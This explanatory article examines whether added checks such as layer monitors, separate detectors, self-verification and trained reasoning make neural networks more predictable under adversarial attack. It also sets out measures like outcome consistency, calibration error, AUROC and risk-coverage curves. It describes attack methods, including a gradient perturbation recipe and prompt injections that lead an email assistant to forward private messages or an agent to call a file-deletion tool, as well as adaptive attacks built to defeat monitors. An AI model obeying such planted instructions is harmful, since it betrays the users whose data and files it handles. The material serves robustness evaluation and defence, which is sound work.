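# Do added reasoning or self-checking modules make neural networks more predictable under attack?

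## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Image classifiers, which label pictures, are neural networks, and so are the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. Nobody writes down the rules such a network follows, so nobody can read them to predict where it will fail. Researchers have known for more than a decade that people can deliberately make these networks fail.

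Many developers add checks to neural networks, and they often claim that the combined system behaves more predictably on hostile or unfamiliar inputs. An *added check* is any component outside the base model that inspects, criticises or verifies the base model's input, internal state or answer. The *base model* is the same network without the check. The claim is plausible but can't be tested as stated, because hostile and unfamiliar inputs are different things and "predictably" tends to cover several properties at once.

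### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered or chosen so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled it a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

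The recipe fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the error. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

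Goodfellow and colleagues trace the effect to simple addition. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. Suppose ten thousand pixels feed one such sum, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If each pixel shifts randomly up or down by 0.007, the effects mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.07. If each shift instead has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by 0.007 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 7, a hundred times as far, although no pixel has shifted more than before.

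*Prompt injection* is an attack specific to language models. They receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so an attacker who controls some of the data can hide instructions in it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests a harmless version. The model gets a factual question and a web page that contains both the correct answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The attack succeeds if the model outputs that word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes a more serious risk in deployed systems, where a planted instruction could make an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker. Here the user is the victim, whereas in a *jailbreak* the user is the attacker and tries to get the model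 past its own restrictions.

An *out-of-distribution input* is an input unlike the training data, whether or not anyone intended harm. For example, a classifier trained on daylight street scenes receives one when the car drives into fog at night. Unlike fog, an attacker looks for the classifier's weak points and can try again after a failure. The error rate on a fair sample of foggy pictures therefore estimates how often the classifier will fail in fog, while the error rate on attacked pictures depends on how hard the attacker worked, and a better attacker may cause more errors.

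The two categories overlap. Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the training data or from outside it, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot be relied on to find every attack. Zaremba and colleagues used two different kinds of image set: ImageNet-A, which consists of natural pictures that its makers selected for being hard to classify, and Attack-Bard, in which researchers had altered the pixels to mislead Google's model Bard. Real attackers may not use gradients. In a case that Vassilev and colleagues retell, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

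### Threat models and the rates that depend on them

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, what they can see, what they may change and how many tries they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, "this classifier resists attack" is trivially false if the attacker may replace the whole picture. An experiment could contradict the more specific claim that the classifier keeps its answer when an attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range.

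*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two kinds of goal for an attack on a classifier. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker chose.

Access usually refers to what the attacker can see. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows the full system, including its architecture and weights. With *black-box* access, they can send inputs and see the outputs, but know little or nothing else. Gray-box access falls between the two, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box case, in which the attacker cannot query the model at all. The same paper argues for white-box testing because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately; a defence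 that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

Attackers can still do a lot with only black-box access. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool classifiers with typically under a thousand queries. An attacker can also prepare inputs on a model they control and send them to another model. The Attack-Bard images, made to attack Bard, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time.

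An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If a check lets 2% of attempts through and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 25 attempts gets through at least once about 40% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues gave their automated attacker up to 25 attempts, with feedback on each failure, so that later attempts could improve on earlier ones.

Two rates summarise the outcome of a test. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the outcome they wanted. *Robust accuracy* is the share of attacked inputs that the system still answers correctly. The two need not add up to 100%. Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer "42" to 100 arithmetic problems that have other answers. The model gives 60 correct answers, 25 answers of "42" and 10 other wrong answers, and declines 5 times. The attack success rate is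 25% and robust accuracy is 60%. If the attacker's goal had been any wrong answer, the attack success rate on the same outputs would have been 35%.

Ordinary accuracy should be reported alongside both. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 image classifier with about a billion parameters that labelled 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The 71% figure applies only to that limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or attack objectives. For example, if a paper reports a 10% attack success rate for its own method and 30% for a rival's, the comparison shows little if the rival faced a stronger attacker.

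### Five kinds of added check

Added checks differ in what they take as input and in how much they share with the base model. Sharing matters because whatever misleads the model may also mislead the check.

| Kind of check | What it reads | What it shares with the base model | When it enters the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on internal layers | The network's internal activations | The features that the network computes | Usually after training |
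| Separate detector or verifier network | The input, the answer or both | No weights in principle, but often similar training data | After or alongside training, with its own training or only its own prompt |
| Logical rules over several predictions | The outputs of several predictors | Nothing in the rules themselves; possibly much in the predictors | Usually after training, though extra predictors need training of their own |
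| Self-verification in text | The task and the model's own answer | All or nearly all weights | Usually after training, through a prompt |
| Trained long reasoning | The input and the reasoning so far | All weights | During training |

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents SelfChecker, a monitor on the internal layers of image classifiers. It builds on an earlier finding that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in a middle layer and loses it by the last. SelfChecker records how each layer's activations are distributed over the training images of each class. When a new image arrives, it finds the class whose training activations are most similar at each layer. If the在 results for most of a selected set of layers differ from the network's final answer, SelfChecker raises an alarm. The network needs no retraining. But the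 monitor relies entirely on features that the network computed, so an attack that distorts those features early on also distorts the monitor's evidence.

A separate detector avoids that dependence in principle. Deployers of language models often use a second language model, with its own fine-tuning or prompt, to classify inputs or outputs as harmful. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can also be attacked and that their failures may correlate with those of the model they monitor. Older evidence helps explain why separate weights may not be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

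This also matters for logical rules. Suppose one network names a road sign, another names its shape, and a rule says that a stop sign must be an octagon. An attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit has to fool both networks in a way that fits the rule. How much harder that is depends on whether one altered image can fool both. The rule has no weights to attack, but it can only be as reliable as the predictions it uses.

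In self-verification, the check shares nearly everything with the process that produced the answer. In the agent tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the model finished its task and was then prompted to rate its own confidence. Because this method adds no new weights, it needs few extra resources, but a false belief behind the answer can also affect the review, as can any planted instruction that remains in the text.

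Trained long reasoning differs from the other cases because it has no separate component. OpenAI's o1 models, which Zaremba and colleagues tested, work through a problem in text before they answer. This ability comes from training, so an operator can only adjust how much the model reasons, and a tester cannot remove the reasoning to recover an otherwise identical base model. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks and datasets in their study.

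### Being right, resisting attack and being predictable

The claim that adding a check makes a network "more predictable under attack" conflates accuracy, robustness and predictability. A system is accurate when its answers are correct, and robust when an adversary working within the threat model fails to achieve their goal. It is predictable when people can tell beforehand what it will do, for instance because repeated runs on the same input give the same result, or because its stated confidence is lower on the answers that turn out to be wrong.

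Making a network more resistant to attack does not guarantee that its confidence will be a better guide to when it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that recognised handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. They then trained a network of the same kind on attacked images, and its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Yet when the new network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a user relying on low confidence to spot errors would have had little warning.

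Correctness and predictability are also different properties. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks is as accurate as one that fails on a random tenth, but only the first allows its operator to plan around the failures. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their scores cover faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions, but not deliberate attacks, so a high score is not evidence of how an agent handles hostile inputs.

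A system can be predictable even when attacks on it always succeed. Suppose the email assistant reads the same planted instruction in five separate runs and forwards the private messages every time. Attack success is 100%. Outcome consistency, which measures how often repeated runs on the same input end in the same result, is also perfect, because the version used by Rabanser and colleagues scores five failures as highly as five successes. If an added check then blocks the instruction in three of the five runs, attack success drops to 40%, and the assistant becomes safer but less repeatable.

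### Three testable questions

The claim becomes testable once it is split into three questions:

1. Does the check lower the attack success rate, under a stated threat model?
2. Does it make the remaining failures easier to foresee?
3. Do both effects survive an attacker who knows about the check?

A yes to one of these questions is not evidence of a yes to the others. On standard image datasets, Xiao and colleagues found that SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.56% of the network's wrong predictions and 2.04% of its correct ones. Those figures bear on the second question, because an alarm shows the operator which answers to distrust, though SelfChecker missed about two in five wrong answers. They do not settle the first or third question, because the design assumes that inputs in deployment resemble the training and validation data, and an attacker has no reason to use only such inputs.

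The third question calls for an *adaptive attack*, which the tester designs or optimises against the whole system, including the check. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against relatively weak adversaries and then failed against more powerful attacks. A favourable answer to the first two questions therefore holds only for the kind of attacker tested.

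## Choosing a measure of predictability

An operator can predict a system's failures from its past results on the same input or from its confidence on the current run. Outcome consistency measures how reliably those past results repeat. Expected calibration error, AUROC, the Brier score and the risk-coverage curve measure how useful the confidence is, but a system can do well on one and badly on another.

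All five measures need a definition of success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions (including adversarial ones) and documented evidence. They count unacceptable actions as failures, as well as wrong outputs, so an email assistant that summarises an inbox correctly but also forwards private messages to an attacker has failed. They also count a justified refusal to answer as reliable, so a tester has to decide how to score abstentions, which the next section discusses.

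### Outcome consistency

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of T tasks several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues, in the version of their study published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), use this formula:

C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task adds 1 to the sum if the system always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The term (2p − 1)² equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance to that maximum.

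Suppose systems A and B both have 60% robust accuracy on ten attacked inputs. A always succeeds on six of them and always fails on the other four, so its consistency is 1. B succeeds 60% of the time on every input, so its consistency is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Only A's operator can find the inputs that cause failures by testing and send similar cases to a person.

The difference also matters to an attacker who can resubmit the same input. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, discuss two relevant measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. With five attempts, both are 60% for A. For B, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%. An attacker who needs one wrong answer and can submit each input five times therefore succeeds on 40% of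 inputs against A and 92% against B.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. This separates steady success from steady failure, which outcome consistency treats alike. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, shows that a stable average can hide inconsistent results on individual cases. It ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94, yet the agent passed only 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its outcome consistency was therefore between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on how many runs passed in each mixed case.

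Testing a system with only a few runs per task makes it look more consistent than it is. Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass rates observed over a few runs contain estimation noise as well as real differences between tasks. Because the formula squares the distance from one half, this noise raises the score. If the true consistency is C, the expected score with K runs per task is C + (1 − C)/K. System B, whose true consistency is 0.04, would score about 0.23 on average in a five-run test. Testers can correct the bias in an observed score S by computing (K·S − 1)/(K − 1), but they should still give both systems they compare the same number of runs.

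Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran each question up to 64 times to find out how many runs are enough. They measured the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. The ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

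The ICC can also rank systems differently from outcome consistency. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time and had an ICC of 0.30. GPT-5 with search was right 44.2% of the time and had an ICC of 0.63. By that measure, GPT-5 was much more reliable. But a rough conversion of the same figures gives an outcome consistency of about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, because GPT-4o failed so regularly. A paper that claims a gain in "consistency" has to name the formula. (Error-incoherence, which measures how much of a model's error comes from variation between runs, appears in a later section.)

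Naming the formula may not be enough to identify it, because Rabanser and colleagues corrected theirs after an early preprint. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a page that documents the study's scores, still showed the old version in March 2026. That version divided the sample variance of a task's results by p(1 − p) and subtracted the ratio from 1. With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 for any mixed result, so the score was negative and the formula rounded it up to 0. A task that an agent solved in four of five runs therefore scored the same as one it solved in three. The corrected formula gives these tasks 0.36 and 0.04, so the older scores can't be compared with the ICML ones.

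### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

The other measures compare a stated confidence, between 0 and 1, with what happened. For an image classifier, this confidence is usually the probability it assigns to its chosen label. Rabanser and colleagues used the agents' own confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, because companies that sell access to leading models often do not expose the internal probabilities.

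**Expected calibration error** (ECE) tests whether confidence matches the observed rate of success. The tester sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The Princeton page uses ten bins of equal width. The best score is zero. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate a bad score with an imaginary coding team that automatically blocks any software change that an agent is more than 85% confident contains a bug. If the agent's warnings at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the team blocks dozens of good changes.

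A system can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. A system that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check first. Calibration errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose half the answers in the 0.6–0.7 bin have confidence 0.62 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.68 and are right 50% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the more confident answers are right less often.

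**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ · tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

A value of 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. How ties are scored matters when a system repeatedly outputs the same few confidence values. This version, from the Princeton page, gives constant confidence a score of 0.5. The formula in the ICML paper omits the term for ties, so applied literally it would give a score of 0.

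AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values. A system that outputs 0.99 when right and 0.98 when wrong gets a perfect score, even though every answer it gives with 0.98 confidence is wrong. AUROC is also undefined when a system gets everything right or everything wrong.

**The Brier score** combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

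Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, although Rabanser and colleagues publish 1 minus the score so that higher is better on all their scales. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability rather than exaggerating.

System A shows how the measures come apart. Its answers stay the same in the following table, and only its stated confidence changes.

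| Confidence that A states | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on every input | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 on its six successes, 0 on its four failures | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.09, the square of the 0.3 calibration gap, to the Brier score. The remaining 0.24 comes from giving all ten inputs the same confidence. A check that only lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 would improve both the ECE and the Brier score without helping anyone identify the four failures.

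If system B states 0.6 everywhere, its scores match those in the first row, but it has much less room to improve than A. Someone who has watched A's earlier runs can predict every outcome and reach a Brier score of 0. No forecast of B made from the input alone can be expected to beat 0.24, because every input is equally likely to go wrong. In general, the best expected score for such a forecast is (1 − C)/4, where C is the true outcome consistency. A system that states its confidence after a run can do better, because it can use what happened during the run, such as a tool error.

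The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the confidence. A system with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1 − a). This is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at either 90% or 10%. Reporting a(1 − a) next to the Brier score shows how much more the system's confidence tells a tester than its average accuracy alone.

### The risk-coverage curve

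If a system may decline to answer, the operator needs to know how often the answers it does give are wrong. *Coverage* is the share of inputs answered, and *risk* is the error rate on those inputs. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a tester ranks the answers by confidence and computes the risk for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

With perfect confidence, A can answer 60% of inputs at zero risk. At 80% coverage, two of every eight answers are failures, so risk is 25%, and at full coverage it is 40%. Constant confidence provides no way to rank A's answers, so expected risk is 40% at every level of coverage.

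The Princeton page reduces the curve to one number by averaging the risk over all coverage levels and rescaling the result so that a random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. This score penalises confident mistakes more than AUROC does. Suppose A ranks one failure above everything else, then its six successes, then the other three failures. AUROC is still 0.75, because A ranks 18 of the 24 pairs correctly. The risk-coverage score is only about 0.15, because the confident failure is among the accepted answers at every level of coverage. An attacker who can produce even a few very confident errors would lower the score in the same way.

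An operator still can't set the threshold from a single number. They need the curve itself and some idea of how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unanswered question.

### What 15 agents showed without an attacker

Rabanser and colleagues applied most of these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents, using software tools over several steps.

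The study used two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps. The second was the airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks mattered most for measuring predictability, because an error in the answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident.

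Each agent attempted each task five times. If a model had a temperature setting, which controls how random its word choices are, the researchers set it to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. The researchers warn that their figures may therefore overestimate the reliability of agents that run at a higher temperature.

Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Some models became more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions, probably because they failed every time.

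Calibration was poor to begin with but improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On τ-bench, every agent was still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed even modest gains. Calibration was better on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination did not show the same pattern as calibration. It generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Recent models had therefore become better at estimating how often they succeed on GAIA without becoming better at telling which answers were wrong. The τ-bench trend calls for caution because most models' risk-coverage curves there looked no better than random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could modestly improve their accuracy on τ-bench by dropping low-confidence answers, whereas most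 models could do so to some extent on GAIA. τ-bench also has only 26 tasks, so there are few failures to rank for a capable model, and small differences in its discrimination scores deserve little weight.

Models trained to reason at length were generally more reliable than the others, but they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly better on predictability in GAIA or on consistency in τ-bench. Only GPT-5.2 appears in the study both with and without reasoning. The other comparisons are between models that differ in many ways, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning.

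The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample and that they tested each with a single *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. For a claim about attacks, however, the most important limit is that the study included no adversarial attacks, which the researchers leave to future work. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, by the same researchers, draws on an earlier version of the study with 14 models and stresses that agents behave inconsistently and cannot tell when they are likely to fail "even without adversaries". The study's results can serve as a baseline for tests under attack.

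### Carrying the measures over to attacked inputs

The formulas can be applied to attacked inputs, but a tester has to decide what to compare and what to keep fixed. The tester should report each measure on clean inputs, under random perturbation and under the strongest attack they could find within the threat model. The random perturbation should be as large as the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. For images, that could mean shifting each pixel up or down at random by the attacker's full ε. For an agent that reads web pages, it could mean inserting harmless text of the same length as the planted instructions. If a score falls equally under random changes and under attack, the system is fragile in general, but if it falls only under attack, ordinary robustness tests would have missed the problem.

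A tester can repeat runs under attack either by running the system several times on one saved attacked input or by rerunning the whole attack from the start. Measuring outcome consistency requires saved inputs, because rerunning the attack mixes the system's variation with the attacker's. The tester should also exclude the run in which the attack first succeeded. An attacker who tries 100 inputs against a variable system and keeps the one that worked may have been lucky, and new runs show how often that input works.

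Testers should use clean data to make other choices, such as the confidence scale and the threshold for answering. An operator does not know in advance which inputs are hostile, so tuning them on attacked inputs gives the system information it won't have in use. The table lists what to fix for each measure and how a successful attack could still leave a good score.

| Measure | What to fix before the attack | How the score can mislead |
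|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | The number of runs and the definition of success | It is 1 if the attack works every time |
| Calibration error | The bins and any rescaling of confidence | It is 0 if the system always fails and states zero confidence |
| AUROC | The treatment of ties | It is undefined if every attack works, and unstable if nearly every one does |
| Brier score | The confidence scale | It can improve as accuracy falls below 50% |
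| Risk-coverage curve | The confidence threshold for answering | Risk can stay low because the system answers almost nothing |

For this reason, the attack success rate should be reported alongside each of these scores. Suppose that the calibrated version of system A faces a stronger attack and always fails on nine of the ten inputs, while its confidence drops to 0.1 on every input. Its consistency is still 1, its calibration error is still 0, and its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.09. But the attack success rate, counting any wrong answer as a success, has risen from 40% to 90%.

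A tester should report AUROC on attacked inputs alone and on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs in a stated proportion. An operator sees the mixture, but a system can score well on it just by being less confident on attacked inputs in general, even if it cannot distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

For the risk-coverage curve, the most useful figures are the risk and coverage at the threshold chosen on clean data. Suppose a system answers 70% of clean inputs at that threshold and gets 5% of those answers wrong. If an attack leaves coverage at 70% but raises the error rate to 50%, the threshold no longer protects the user. If the error rate stays at 5% but coverage falls to 10%, the threshold still protects the user, but the attacker has made the system nearly useless. The curve alone does not show which has happened, because it does not mark where the clean threshold now falls.

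The strongest attack may differ from one measure to the next. An attack that causes the most wrong answers may leave confidence low on all of them, while a weaker one may cause fewer wrong answers, all with high confidence. Attackers can also target the confidence score directly, as a later section describes. A tester who searches only for the highest attack success rate has found a worst case for that rate, and should label the calibration and AUROC figures as results under that particular attack.

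## Comparing a model with and without the added check

To find out what an added check contributes, a tester needs to compare the system's score under attack with that of an otherwise identical system without the check. The table lists the controls in setup order, with the rival explanation each one rules out.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same base model | The checked system started with a better network |
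| Same training data | The extra examples helped, whatever the check did |
| Check switched off or replaced by an inert one | Any added text, delay or random rejection would have had the same effect |
| Equal inference-time compute | The system did better only because it computed for longer |
| Same attack budget | The attacker tried harder against the base model |
| Clean performance reported | The check stops attacks by stopping ordinary work too |

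### Same model, same data, inert check

Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of an added check, even when their results differ greatly. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. DeepThinkVLA writes out a plan before it moves, RD-VLA refines an internal state in a loop without producing text, and OpenVLA-OFT does neither. The researchers attacked the camera images in simulation with ten gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Under attack, DeepThinkVLA completed 49.8% of its tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 18.2%, and RD-VLA completed none.

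Written plans seem to protect the models here, but the models also differ in size (from 0.5 to about 7 billion parameters), fine-tuning and the component that outputs movements. The models' ranking also depends on the attack. When the attacker took only one gradient step, with the same pixel limit, OpenVLA-OFT completed 83.5% of its tasks and DeepThinkVLA completed 55.8%.

If a check is trained on attacked examples, the base model should be trained on them too. Such training made Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network much more robust without any check. If a paper compares a detector trained on these examples with a classifier that wasn't, any improvement may therefore come from the examples rather than the detector.

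An inert check has the side effects of the real one but does no checking. An inert detector could reject inputs at random, at the same rate as the real detector. An inert self-verification prompt could be an instruction of equal length about something unrelated. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes an experiment that lacked this control. Leong gave language models a file-deletion tool and text that an attacker could have forged, such as records in the agent's memory. To simulate a filter, Leong replaced the forged text with a notice that it had failed verification. The average rate at which the 37 models made the attacker's tool call fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. But, as Leong acknowledges, the simulated filter both removed the attack and added a notice, which may have made the models more cautious. A third condition, with the forged text removed and no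 notice, would separate the two effects.

Switching off a component can itself hurt performance. A model that learned to act after reasoning may do badly without it even when it isn't under attack, so the tester should compare clean performance with the component on and off. If the component can't be removed, the tester can vary how much it does. Trinh and colleagues ran RD-VLA's internal loop for 4, 8 and 12 steps. Clean success was 72.8%, 88.0% and 89.2%, which suggests that 4 steps took the model too far from its training conditions but 8 did not. Extra steps did not make the model less vulnerable to attack. It failed every task at all three settings, and the attack displaced its movements by almost the same amount each time.

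### Equal compute, with voting as the rival

Most checks need extra computation, which the base model could use in another way. For a language model, the standard alternative is *majority voting*, also called self-consistency. The model answers the same question several times, and the system returns the most common answer. It can also abstain when too few answers agree.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compared a verifier with voting on 100 graduate-level science questions, and did not test either under attack. The verifier rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, has language models judge each step, and then certifies the answer or declines to do so. The base model alone was right 56.3% of the time. The verifier certified an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right, an apparent gain of 31 points.

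However, the verifier generated about 8.5 times as many tokens per question as the base model used for one answer. The researchers therefore gave the base model eight votes per question and set the agreement threshold so that it also answered 35% of the questions. It got 82.9% of those right. The remaining difference, 4.8 points before rounding, has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show whether the verifier is better than voting.

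The number of votes that makes a fair comparison with the verifier depends on whether input tokens count as compute. The verifier reads more text than it writes, and if input tokens count as well as output tokens, its budget would cover 19 votes. With 30 votes, which used 1.57 times the verifier's total tokens, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

Voting works when samples often give the right answer and their wrong answers vary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that voting can fail when many samples share the same misconception. A successful attack can cause this. Systems A and B from the previous section both have 60% robust accuracy. Voting over five samples leaves A at 60%, because its answers never change. It raises B to about 68% even if all B's wrong answers are the same, and higher if they differ.

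Voting lowers accuracy on some questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems and found that 64 votes raised one model's accuracy from 25.2% to 30.5% but left another very slightly less accurate than a single answer. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how well an ideal rule could perform given advance knowledge of whether voting would help on each question. It beat always voting over five answers in all 12 of their test cases, using 23–30% of the compute. A tester should therefore report results for the single answer as well as the vote, and choose the voting rule on clean data before the attack begins.

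The tester also has to store every answer. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) explains that a record of which answers were right isn't enough to reconstruct the vote. If four of nine answers are right, the vote succeeds when the five wrong answers all differ but fails when they are all the same.

### The same attack budget

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken a common mistake in reporting attack success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. When testing an added check, the equivalent mistake is to allow a different number of tries against each system. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success against either system, ten tries against the base model and one against the checked system would give attack success rates of about 40% and 5%. The check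 would appear to reduce attack success eightfold even though it had no effect.

The tester should also state whether the attacker is limited by time or by number of queries, and apply the same limit to both systems. If a check doubles the time per answer, an attacker with one hour gets half as many tries as before, but an attacker with 1,000 queries gets the same number.

### Counting abstentions

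Many checks work by rejecting answers, which lowers the attack success rate even when they are bad at choosing which ones to reject. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacked inputs and counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. The base model gets 40 right and 60 wrong. The check rejects 15 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones.

| System | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
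| Base model | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Base model with half its answers rejected at random (average) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Base model with the check | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Attack success falls from 60% to 25%, but robust accuracy also falls, from 40% to 25%. Rejecting 50 answers at random would leave only 30 wrong ones, so 30 points of the 35-point drop in attack success come from answering less often. The other 5 come from the check's ability to pick out wrong answers. The evidence for that ability is weak, because random rejection would catch at least 35 wrong answers about one time in 30.

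The value of this check depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer carries a penalty. The check gives up 15 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones, so it is better than answering everything if the penalty is more than 15/35, or about 0.43. If the penalty is more than 1, declining everything is better still, because half of the remaining answers are wrong. The check is therefore the best of the three policies only when the penalty is between about 0.43 and 1. An operator can repeat this calculation at any point on the risk-coverage curve.

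Trinh and colleagues tested a guard for DeepThinkVLA that abstains in this way. It flags an episode if the written plan doesn't fit the instruction or if the arm's movements look unusual. Under the ten-step attack, 42.2% of episodes succeeded without a flag, down from 49.8% with no guard. The researchers point out that a guard can only lower this percentage, because stopping an arm that was about to fail doesn't count as a success.

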